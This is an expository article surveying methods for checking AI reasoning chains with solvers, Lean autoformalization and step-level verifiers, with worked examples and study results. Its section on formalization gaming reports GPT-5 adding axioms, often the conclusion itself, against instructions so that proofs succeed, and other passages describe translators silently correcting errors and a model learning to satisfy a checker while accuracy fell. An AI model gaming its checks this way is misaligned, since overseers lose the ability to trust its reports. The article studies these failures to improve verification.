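Checking a proof can also require equipment that few readers have. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

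None of these checks tests a chain of thought. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The Lean proof is a separate text, and it can be correct even if the model's steps toward the theorem were full of errors. This isn't a problem for mathematicians, but someone who wants to know whether a model's reasoning about a tax claim is sound needs a method that tests the steps in the chain of thought.

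### How a solver tests a step

A solver such as Z3 takes a list of formal statements and looks for a situation in which they are all true. If one exists, the list is satisfiable. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the checker gives the solver the premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion. In symbols:

premises ⊨ conclusion exactly when premises ∪ {not conclusion} is unsatisfiable.

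A step is valid if there is no case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false, and the solver searches for such a case.

In the pencil example, the premises are total = 3 × 12 and left = total − 10, and the conclusion is left = 26. The solver receives both premises and the negated conclusion, left ≠ 26. No values satisfy all three, so the step is valid. Without the second premise, the solver can return the counterexample total = 36 and left = 5, which shows that the step is missing a premise connecting the pencils left to the total.

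A second test uses the conclusion itself instead of its negation to check whether the premises rule the conclusion out. Together, the two tests show whether a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is left open. Sometimes a solver stops without an answer, especially on statements about "every" object of some kind. The premises also have to be consistent. If they contradict each other, no situation satisfies them, and the solver will report that any conclusion follows.

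Solvers save a lot of work because nobody has to write the proof. But users have to trust a program far larger than Lean's kernel, unless the solver also outputs a proof that a small checker can confirm.

### VeriCoT and Charlie's benefit

*VeriCoT* applies this test to chains of thought about rules, laws and medicine. It keeps a growing set of established statements, empty at first, and does the following for each step:

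1. A language model translates the step into a formula, declaring new vocabulary if it needs any. If this fails repeatedly, the step is **untranslatable**.
2. Z3 tests whether the established statements rule the formula out. If they do, the step is a **contradiction**.
3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the established statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither follows nor conflicts, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, the documents or common sense. The method discards any that conflict with what it has established and runs Z3 again. If the formula still doesn't follow, the step is **ungrounded**.

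In the worked example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document grants a benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀x means "for every x" and ∃y means "there is a y".

| Step | Formula | Premise added | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same formula | Context (the question) |
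| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | ∀x. (age(x, 2023) < 21 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | Context (the document) |
| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | None | |

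The second step doesn't follow from the first, since nothing so far connects ages to birth years. The model proposes the missing premise that nobody's age is more than the current year minus their year of birth. Z3 then receives this premise, Charlie's birth year and the negated conclusion, age(charlie, 2023) > 18. The first two limit Charlie's age to at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, which contradicts the negated conclusion, so the step passes. The third step states a narrower rule than the document does, and it follows because everyone who is 18 or under is also under 21. The last step follows without a new premise.

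If the last step had said that Charlie does not qualify, it would have been a contradiction. If the document had contained no rule about children and parents, the third step would have been ungrounded. With the formulas in the table, a wrong second step, "Charlie is at most 15", would not follow from the common-sense premise, but it would not contradict it either, although the VeriCoT paper says it would. The premise is only that Charlie is at most 18, and a boy of 12 meets both limits. The solver could prove a contradiction only if it also had a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one.

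The first row of the table shows a weakness in the method, because the added premise is identical to the step. This is harmless here, since the question states those facts. But a model could propose "Charlie qualifies" as common sense, and Z3 would accept the last step because every statement follows from itself. The method has an optional stage in which a language model judges whether the documents support each contextual premise and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. By this single model's judgment, 87% to 96% of the contextual premises and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones passed, depending on the data.

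#### What a low pass rate costs

A chain passes only if every step does. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three collections of questions: ProofWriter (small artificial sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (American tax law).

| Data | Chains that pass | Right answers among chains that pass | Right answers among all chains | Right answers among chains that fail |
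|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

The last column follows from the other three. On ProofWriter, failing the check is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong, but on the legal and medical questions, chains that fail are right nearly as often as chains overall. Passing is slightly more informative on those questions, raising the share of right answers by seven percentage points on SARA and three on BioASQ.

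Out of 100 tax questions, the model answers 80 correctly, but only about 13 of those answers come with a chain that passes. With such a low pass rate, a tax office that required verified reasoning would have to send 85 cases to a person, including 67 that the model answered correctly. Some of those 67 chains probably contain bad steps and should fail. Others fail because of a poor translation or a premise that the model didn't generate, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

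When every step must pass, long chains are the least likely to pass. If each step had an 80% chance of passing independently of the others, a chain of eight steps would pass only 17% of the time. This may partly explain why tax law, which consists largely of explicit rules, has a lower pass rate than medicine.

Most chains that pass would fail without the added premises. When VeriCoT's developers turned off premise generation, the pass rate fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter and from 15.2% to 0.6% on SARA. Ordinary reasoning leaves so much unstated that a solver given only the written text would reject almost every chain.

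The developers also gave the model its failed checks and asked it to revise the chain. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter and 25.2% on SARA, while the share of right answers among passing chains fell slightly on both. Although the revised chain may well be a better argument, it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model wrote it after answering and in response to the failed checks.

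### Checking while the model writes

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LogicTrack* that checking a finished chain is too late, because by then an early error has affected the later steps and a user may have acted on the answer. Their system checks each step before the model writes the next one. It divides a step into its context (given premises and earlier conclusions), its explanation (background assumptions, such as that a father is a parent) and its conclusion. A model translates all three for a solver, which tests whether the context, the explanation and the negated conclusion are together unsatisfiable.

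Each step then receives a score:

SBR = λ · R_fidelity + (1 − λ) · R_verify

SBR stands for solver-based backtracking reward, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. R_fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the given material, the background assumptions are acceptable and none of these conflict, and 0 otherwise. R_verify is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation remains malformed after several attempts. If the solver can't decide, R_verify is a fraction α, since the step may be correct but beyond what the solver can handle. The system keeps a step if its score and the average score so far both reach set thresholds. Otherwise, the model gets a short description of the failure and rewrites the step.

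Suppose λ and α are both 0.5. A well-grounded step that follows from its premises scores 1, and a well-grounded step that the solver can't decide scores 0.75. A well-grounded step that the solver refutes scores 0.5, the same as a valid step from an invented premise. Because the score is a sum, the threshold determines whether good grounding can make up for a lack of validity, or the reverse.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini gained most on ProofWriter, where its accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. But accuracy fell in roughly three out of ten combinations of model and question set, usually by a few points. The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA, a collection of logic puzzles from exams. The model learned from the feedback to write steps that the solver accepted, so the share of steps that failed the check dropped from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy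 fell from 62% to 55%.

An experiment on the tax questions suggests that the solver isn't responsible for most of the gains in accuracy. Hu and colleagues ran the system with each half of the score alone:

| Score used | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | GPT-4o-mini: steps that fail | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: steps that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 60.3% | 32.6% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
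| Fidelity only | 71.0% | 37.2% | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Solver only | 73.2% | 15.8% | 62.5% | 7.9% |
| Both | 73.2% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 9.9% |

Checking only the premises improved accuracy nearly as much as using the full score, even though more steps then failed the solver's test. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra attempts, which the model without checking didn't get. The solver mainly helps make the written steps valid, which matters for a proof of reasoning whether or not it leads to more right answers.

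### Typed steps and proof-carrying reasoning

Translating every step into logic is wasteful when a step is a sum. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, sort steps into types and check each type differently:

- A COMPUTE step contains an expression, such as 3 * 12, which a program evaluates and compares with the value in the chain.
- An ASSUME step brings in a fact or assumption from the problem.
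- A DEDUCE step names a pattern of inference, such as "if A then B, and A, so B".
- A CONCLUDE step states the answer.

A program also checks that each step refers only to earlier ones and that the chain respects the problem's constraints. For instance, a robot may have to reach a target without entering a forbidden cell. The arithmetic for every move in its plan could be correct, but the plan would still fail if it passed through a forbidden cell.

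A model that translates a faulty chain of reasoning might leave out the constraint that the chain violates. Zhong and colleagues therefore have one model extract the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the chain. A model translates the chain only afterwards.

The types show which verdicts come from a program and which come from a language model, which judges whatever the system can't mechanise. One DEDUCE pattern, direct deduction, covers inferences that fit no other pattern, and a chain that relies heavily on it benefits little from the formal structure.

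PCRLLM, the proof-carrying reasoning method of Li and colleagues, goes further by requiring every step to include the name of the rule it uses. A checker can then test the step against a chosen logic using only the text, even if it came from a commercial model whose workings are secret. The term "proof-carrying" comes from an older technique in computer security.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers that have to run programs from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may only read certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software works out from the program what needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it. The supplier does all the difficult work, and the recipient doesn't have to trust them. If someone alters the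 program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Proof-carrying code depends on programs having an exact meaning, from which the recipient can calculate what the proof must show. An English sentence has no exact meaning that a computer can use, so it must first be translated into a formal language, usually by a language model. An inaccurate translation makes the proof less relevant to the original sentence.

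### What resists formalization

Even a perfect translator would have trouble with vague terms. Suppose Charlie spends most of the year at university and comes home for the holidays. Lawyers could argue over whether he still "lives with" Bob, but the model must either include the formula LivesWith(charlie, bob) among the premises or leave it out. If the model includes it, the solver treats it as just as certain as the year of Charlie's birth.

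Inductive inference is a deeper problem for solvers. A doctor may reason that a drug lowered blood pressure in three good trials and will therefore probably lower it in the next patient. The conclusion could be false even if all three trials were sound, so a solver will mark the step invalid. Adding the premise "a drug that worked in three good trials works in every patient" makes the step valid, but that premise is false. Also, in the logic these solvers use, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, whereas a fourth trial could reasonably change the doctor's mind.

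Formulas can include probabilities, and a solver can check the arithmetic. For example, if two statements each have a probability of at least 0.9, both are true with a probability of at least 0.8. But the solver can't supply the 0.9. The same difficulty arises when a doctor weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects. "The benefit is greater than the harm" is easy to formalize, but all the judgement is in that premise, which the solver doesn't check. A chain of reasoning that treats "very likely" as "true" can also pass every check and still go badly wrong. If ten steps each hold independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them hold is only about 0.6.

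Defenders of partial checking can reply that finding this premise is useful in itself. The solver can't determine whether three trials are enough, but it can show that the recommendation depends on that premise, and a doctor can then debate the premise instead of rereading the whole chain. Checked steps can also be useful when the whole chain doesn't pass. On the tax questions, about two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's steps passed LogicTrack's tests before any rewriting, so a person would have had to look closely at only the remaining third and at the premises behind the rest.

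For example, a shortened version of the question in VeriCoT says that Charlie lives with Bob but not that Bob is his parent. The first added premise includes Parent(bob, charlie) and is labelled "context", so a reader who compares it with that version will see that the text doesn't support it. Without the list of premises, a reader could easily miss the word "parent" in the chain's first sentence. Charlie qualifies for the benefit only if Bob is his parent, because living with a friend wouldn't be enough.

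However, the list sometimes includes premises the chain doesn't need. In the same experiments, the judge considered only 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises necessary for the steps they supported. A reader who doubts an unnecessary premise may reject a step that holds without it.

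## Whether the formal version says what the text said

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has confirmed that a formal statement follows from the axioms. The kernel doesn't receive the original text, so it can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing. Solvers have the same limit, so the verdicts of VeriCoT and LogicTrack are only as reliable as a language model's translations.

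Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three possible translations of a theorem from calculus, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (The numbers from 0 to 1, with both ends included, are a compact set.) In ordinary language, the three Lean statements are:

| | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K | Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True, and the intended theorem |
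| B | K is compact, and f is continuous on K | The same as in A | False, because an empty set contains no x |
| C | The same as in A | For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | True but trivial, since x can be y itself |

All three are well-formed Lean, and Lean would accept a proof of C as readily as a proof of A. B is closest to the English wording, which doesn't mention that the set has to contain something. Mathematicians take that for granted, so a good translator has to add some of what the text leaves out, but adding too much can hide an error.

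### Three ways a translation can fail

A translation has fidelity if the formal statement means what the original text meant, errors included. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, draw two requirements from this: a valid step should become a true statement, and an invalid step should become a false one. They distinguish three failures among translations that are at least well formed:

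- **Error induction** turns a valid step into a false statement, as B does.
- **Silent correction** turns an invalid step into a true statement.
- **Semantic drift** gives a statement that is true or false as it should be but means something else, as C does.

A translation can meet both requirements without being faithful to the text. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. Lean would judge every step correctly, but the translator would have done all the checking.

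Silent correction is the most harmful failure for anyone checking a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes 3 × 12 = 38 and the translator turns this into 3 × 12 = 36. Lean proves the corrected statement, and the checker reports that the original step is valid. Error induction wastes a reviewer's time on a good step, but the reviewer will probably notice the bad translation. Nobody has a reason to look again at a step that passed. A mathematician building a library of true theorems might welcome the correction, but it hides the error that someone checking a chain is looking for.

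### FaithformBench

Cornish and colleagues measure these failures without needing a correct translation for comparison. They took 1,179 error-free chains from the model-written solutions in ProcessBench. GPT-5.2 divided the chains into steps and identified each step's premises. Removing steps that only define something left 12,784. GPT-5.2 then made each one invalid by adding a plausible mistake, such as a wrong sign. Three language models judged 97.8% of these changes effective, and human annotators checking a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgements 95.9% of the time.

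Each translation system receives both versions of every step. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tries to prove each resulting statement and also its negation. Lean checks any proof it finds, so a weak prover leaves some statements undecided but doesn't produce wrong verdicts. Three rates follow:

- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refutes. It measures error induction.
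- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of altered steps whose translation the prover proves. It measures silent correction.
- The autoformalization failure rate (AFFR) is the share of all steps, original and altered, for which the system gives no well-formed statement.

Together they give a lower bound on how often the system is unfaithful:

UFLB = ½ FNR + ½ FPR + AFFR

The bound halves FNR and FPR because each covers only half of the steps. Suppose a system tries to translate 100 steps and an altered version of each. If the prover refutes 5 of the originals and proves 30 of the altered steps, and 20 of the 200 attempts produce no statement, the bound is 0.025 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.275, or 55 failures in 200 attempts.

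The true rate may be higher, because the formula leaves out semantic drift and counts undecided statements as error-free. A high score is therefore good evidence against a system, but a low score could just mean the prover was weak.

#### Which systems corrected errors

Four of the eight systems, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, are small models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean. All four often corrected errors silently, and Goedel did so at the highest rate. Goedel was also the best at keeping valid steps true, and on the three harder collections of problems it was the only one that gave a statement more than 90% of the time. Those two strengths gave it the best overall score of the four, so someone who chose among them by that score would pick the one that silently corrects the most errors.

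Cornish and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. Developers train such systems toward Lean statements with correct proofs, and correcting a mistake makes a statement provable. In a second version of the test, a simple program altered the steps by changing a number or an operator. Goedel's translations of these altered steps were provable even more often, by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder collections. The researchers attribute the rise to cruder errors being easier to correct. Some of it may instead come from steps that the program occasionally left true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

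The other four systems, Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, are general-purpose models, and they corrected far fewer errors. Claude and Gemini had better overall scores than Goedel on every collection. But these models are much larger, and their prompt included an instruction to formalize mistakes exactly as written, with a false sum as an example. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from that of the models' size or training.

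The instruction didn't always work, either. One altered step gave the change from a purchase as the amount paid *plus* the total cost. Claude added this equation as an assumption, so the step followed immediately. Another gave the length of a line segment as 12 instead of the correct 13, and GPT-5.2 translated it as 12 = 12.

#### An equation with no solution

One problem concerns a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. Since 3ˣ⁺² = 3ˣ × 9, the correct next step is 3ˣ⁺² = 45. The altered step gives 51 instead. Apart from the theorem's name, Kimina's translation was:

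```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) :
    3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, one of 0, 1, 2 and so on. But 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number satisfies the hypothesis h, 3ˣ = 5. The theorem requires 3ˣ⁺² = 51 only when h holds, so it has no exceptions and Lean accepts it. Lean would also accept 45 or 7 in place of 51. If x were a real number, it would be about 1.465 and the statement would be false. Kimina did make x real when it translated the original step, which had 45 instead of 51.

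A checker can look for this failure by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. The checker can't reject every statement that fails the test, because proofs by contradiction use contradictory premises on purpose. Other changes of type leave the premises consistent, so this test misses them. For example, Qwen Plus translated the false identity 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) with n as a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides are always 0 and the identity becomes true.

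### Errors that students made

FaithformBench uses artificial errors, but a classroom study found that real errors were also mistranslated more often than correct steps. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets university students write linear algebra proofs in ordinary language. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it and returns feedback. Two researchers who knew the course rated the steps from 23 sessions, and its instructor settled their disagreements. They found unfaithful translations for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (just under 19%) and 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%).

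The most common cause was how LeanSide handles code that doesn't compile. A student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express that product, so the system sends the compiler's message back to the language model and has it try again. The code will compile only if the model inserts the missing transpose. The prompt told the model to preserve students' mistakes, but the retries pushed it to correct them.

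In this case, the failure to compile was the correct result for the step. A system could report such failures instead of retrying, but many come from the translator's own syntax errors, and the students would then have to deal with those too.

### Whether models game the translation

If one model writes both the translation and the proof, it could make a hard proof easy by changing the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) calls this formalization gaming. Under its definition, an unfaithful translation counts as gaming if it lets a proof succeed that a faithful translation would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended this.

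The experiment used two 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced, DeepSeek-R1 and the August version of GPT-5. Each of the 303 problems gave some premises in English and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. The models had to invent the formal vocabulary and write the premises as Lean axioms, so no existing library limited what they could write.

When the models produced the translation and the proof in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found little sign of gaming. Even when told which answer to prove, a model usually reported failure if that answer was wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 cases in which Lean accepted a proof of a wrong answer, and it judged 95 of the translations faithful. A valid proof from faithful premises should give the right answer, so these 95 cases need another explanation. Kim and colleagues found examples of wrong answer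 keys, contradictory premises and mistranslations that Claude had missed.

One version of the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Claude judged 17 of 49 translations (35%) unfaithful with the hint and 12 of 75 (16%) without it. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that pressure to find a proof can affect the translation.

#### Separating the translator from the prover

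In another experiment, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received them in a second call, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases with faulty problems and classified the rest:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
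| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that contradicts the premises | 12 |
| Other, including two acceptable additions | 4 |

The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof. The set-up may have made them more likely, since GPT-5 couldn't fix a bad translation from the first call.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second call. Its errors came in the first call, where it mistranslated premises. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that those Games were held in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, though it noted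 in its reasoning that doing so "would make the theorem trivial".

A program can find GPT-5's addition by comparing the axioms before and after the second call, but it can't find DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because nothing changed between the calls. Claude didn't detect the mistranslation either. Separating the two tasks stops a prover from changing the problem unnoticed, but it doesn't make the translation correct. FaithformBench already separates them, and its translators still corrected errors in the text.

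Gaps like the one between Tokyo and the Olympics are common in ordinary prose. *Know Your Limits*, a study of reasoning about contracts, found that language models often relied on assumptions absent from the text, and that translating for a solver failed to recover the assumptions the solver needed. When a step has such a gap, a translator can leave it unproved or supply the missing premise. Supplying the premise can still be faithful to the text if the system lists it as an addition, as VeriCoT does, so that a reader can reject it.

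### The same theorem by another route

A translation can state a theorem correctly and still lose the argument for it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a proposition from Book I of Euclid's *Elements*: if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid supposes that the sides AB and AC are unequal, with AB longer. He cuts off from AB a length DB equal to AC, then shows that the triangle DBC equals the triangle ACB. This is absurd, because DBC is only a part of ACB.

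One Lean proof of the proposition doesn't use Euclid's argument. It lays the triangle over its mirror image and concludes that AB = AC. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, a rule called proof irrelevance. A successful proof by reflection therefore doesn't show whether Euclid's argument works.

Whether the formal version matches the text matters most when a bad argument supports a true theorem. Mao and colleagues tested an AI-written proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. One line claimed that an angle below the base was a right angle, but that angle is always larger. Because the theorem is true, a system that accepts any proof of it would have found one and approved the result. Their system, Pistis, translated the false line itself and proved its negation.

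Pistis requires a formal proof to follow the written one in five ways:

1. Coverage: the segments into which it divides the written proof make up the whole text, in order.
2. Atomicity: each segment makes a single assertion, along with any assumptions behind it.
3. Atomic faithfulness: the formal version of each assertion and assumption means what the text means.
4. Order: the formal assertions come in the same order as the written ones.
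5. Citation: any earlier proposition that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's assertion.

A script can check coverage, order and citation. Human experts still have to check the other two conditions, though Pistis makes each comparison short. One of these, atomic faithfulness, is translation fidelity for a single statement. Mao and colleagues also point out that the five conditions don't guarantee complete faithfulness. Written proofs leave gaps that Lean won't accept, so every formal proof has to contain something the original author didn't write.

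The researchers applied Pistis to the first three books of the *Elements*. Fourteen reviewers compared some of the results with an earlier formalization without knowing which was which, and judged the Pistis version closer to the textbook in 73% of comparisons. The work also exposed at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the English edition. In one, a step that cuts a line in half cites the proposition about cutting an angle in half. A prover free to choose its own proof would have used the right proposition, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

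### What each remedy leaves open

LeanSide translates each formal statement back into ordinary language so that students can decide whether it says what they meant. The model that does this receives the Lean code but not the student's text, so it can't repeat what the student wrote. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a silent correction helped a student discover the original mistake. In three cases, however, students missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the system had proved the changed statement and put a green mark beside it. Students looked first at the steps with error messages, so silent corrections are the least likely to be checked again because they pass.

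In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check a formalization against a second one instead of relying on a human reader. Their method formalizes a statement, translates it back into ordinary language, formalizes that version and tests whether the two formal statements are equivalent. They applied it to two Texas legal codes and treat equivalence as evidence that the formalization is faithful, though it isn't proof. If the first translation drops an exception from a traffic rule, an accurate back-translation will omit it too, and the two formal statements will match.

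Asking a language model directly whether a translation is faithful has a similar weakness, because the judge can miss the same subtleties as the translator. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of Claude's judgements by hand and found six errors that Claude had missed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires the Lean code to compile and two judges from different companies to approve it. A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but the two may share some.

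#### Testing equivalence

Mohammad and Sheikh try to certify that a formal statement is equivalent to the original by comparing what each one implies and what implies it. A language model reads the original, proposes related statements called probes, and predicts how each should relate to it. An automatic search in Lean then tests how the probes relate to the translation. For example, the original might be the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is also uniformly continuous there, which is a stronger kind of continuity. A translation that leaves out "closed" wrongly implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1 with the ends excluded, so a probe about 1/x exposes the omission.

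The researchers tested this on 2,183 pairs of statements, many with deliberate errors. With the false-alarm rate held at about 3%, the methods found these shares of the unfaithful translations:

| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| Seeing whether the Lean code compiles | 11.4% |
| Seeing whether a prover can prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Translating it back | 58.9% |
| Asking a language model | 63.3% |
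| Probes | 89.6% |

The probes did worst on type errors, such as the one that left 3ˣ = 5 without a solution, finding 66% of them. They also depend on how a language model reads the original text, since the model has to predict which probes should follow from it.

Defining fidelity as equivalence has a deeper problem. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as faithful if Lean's axioms and library prove it equivalent to an acceptable version. But any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense, because each follows from anything. Statements A and C about the maximum of a function are both provable, so C would count as a faithful translation, although the researchers present it as unfaithful. Any two refutable statements are also equivalent, so 0 = 1 would count as a faithful translation of 3 × 12 = 38. The method can distinguish such statements only when its search, which stops after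 30 seconds, fails to find a proof connecting them, so a stronger prover could make it worse at finding mistranslations.

Testing for equivalence is more useful for rules that aren't theorems. Neither "children under 21 qualify" nor "children under 19 qualify" follows from logic alone, and a solver can show that they differ by giving the example of a 20-year-old, who qualifies only under the first. In mathematics, the test has to allow only simple rewriting between the two statements, so it rejects some faithful translations that look very different.

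#### Reading the statements

Human reading is the usual standard for judging all these methods, but people make mistakes too. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection used to test mathematical AI systems, which found 104 false and another 100 unfaithful but not false, together 56% of the sample. Often only the creators of such collections have judged whether the translations are right.

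Reading a statement is still much less work than reading its proof. For a research result, a few specialists can study one theorem and the definitions it uses, and leave millions of lines of proof to Lean. A chain of thought has a statement for every step, and a single problem may take hundreds of steps. A reader can skip the steps that don't lead to the answer, but has to compare each of the others with the original text, including the ones Lean has accepted.

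## Checking steps with models that read ordinary language

A verifier is a language model that reads the steps of a chain as written and judges whether each one is correct. Nobody has to translate the chain into a formal language first, so a verifier can check a diagnosis as easily as a sum. But unlike a proof assistant, it doesn't reach its verdicts by fixed rules. How reliable they are depends on how often the verifier is wrong, and on whether it errs on the same steps as the model that wrote the chain.

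### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Any capable language model can check reasoning steps when asked, but developers also train models for the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a trained verifier that reads the question and the chain up to a given step, then outputs the probability that this step contains no error. Training raises the probability the verifier assigns to the correct label. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives a score for the whole solution. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which step of a failed solution went wrong, and it can reinforce bad steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

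Step labels first came from people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written mathematics solutions, and used it to train a process reward model, the usual name for a model that scores steps. PRM800K became the standard human-labelled training set, but such labels are expensive, and its problems all have short final answers. A later method, Math-Shepherd, replaced annotators by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often the continuations reached the right answer. As Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify*, this count measures whether a step can lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. For example, if a model writes 3 × 12 = 38 but usually corrects it later, the false step gets a good score.

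Training a model to find answers doesn't make it better at checking steps either. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve problems by rewarding correct final answers. Its success rate on its validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score at labelling the steps of proofs barely changed, from 48.2 to 48.3.

### LeanPRM

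LeanPRM uses Lean to label steps written in ordinary language. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorem statements in public Lean collections. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in a single attempt, as numbered steps that each paired a sentence of prose with its Lean code. The researchers did not show the model Lean's response because they needed genuine mistakes to label, and with that feedback the model would have repaired its mistakes or given up.

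Lean then compiled the code. Each sentence has its own piece of code, so a compilation error identifies a single step. Steps before it are labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones are labelled "incorrect". Code can also fail when the mathematics is sound, so a second model uses Lean's error message to classify the fault as mathematical or syntactic. It can try once to fix the syntax, and it discards proofs whose prose and code disagree. Filtering left 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 with an error. Their 152,005 steps were labelled without human annotators and used to train a verifier that takes only the prose as input.

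Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the labels without seeing them. In 99 proofs from the unfiltered set, it disputed 1 of the 52 labelled "correct" and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled "incorrect". A second audit covered 30 flagged steps from each of six classes of error. Four classes concerned the formalization, such as a rewriting rule applied in the wrong direction, and Claude judged 77% to 93% of their flagged steps sound. The researchers removed every proof whose first failure was in one of these four classes. They kept proofs that first failed in the other two, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, which were the largest mathematical classes. Claude judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound in each. The researchers think most of the steps Claude judged sound are good steps whose Lean code failed, though Claude may also have missed real errors. Either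 way, the "incorrect" labels are much less reliable than the "correct" ones.

During training, the verifier reads a proof, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the verifier flags only step 6. The two shares are 1 and ½, so R_step is 0.5 and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The multiplication stops the verifier from earning credit for its step labels by giving every step the same one. On this proof, accepting everything earns nothing, and rejecting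 everything earns only the 0.3 for the verdict.

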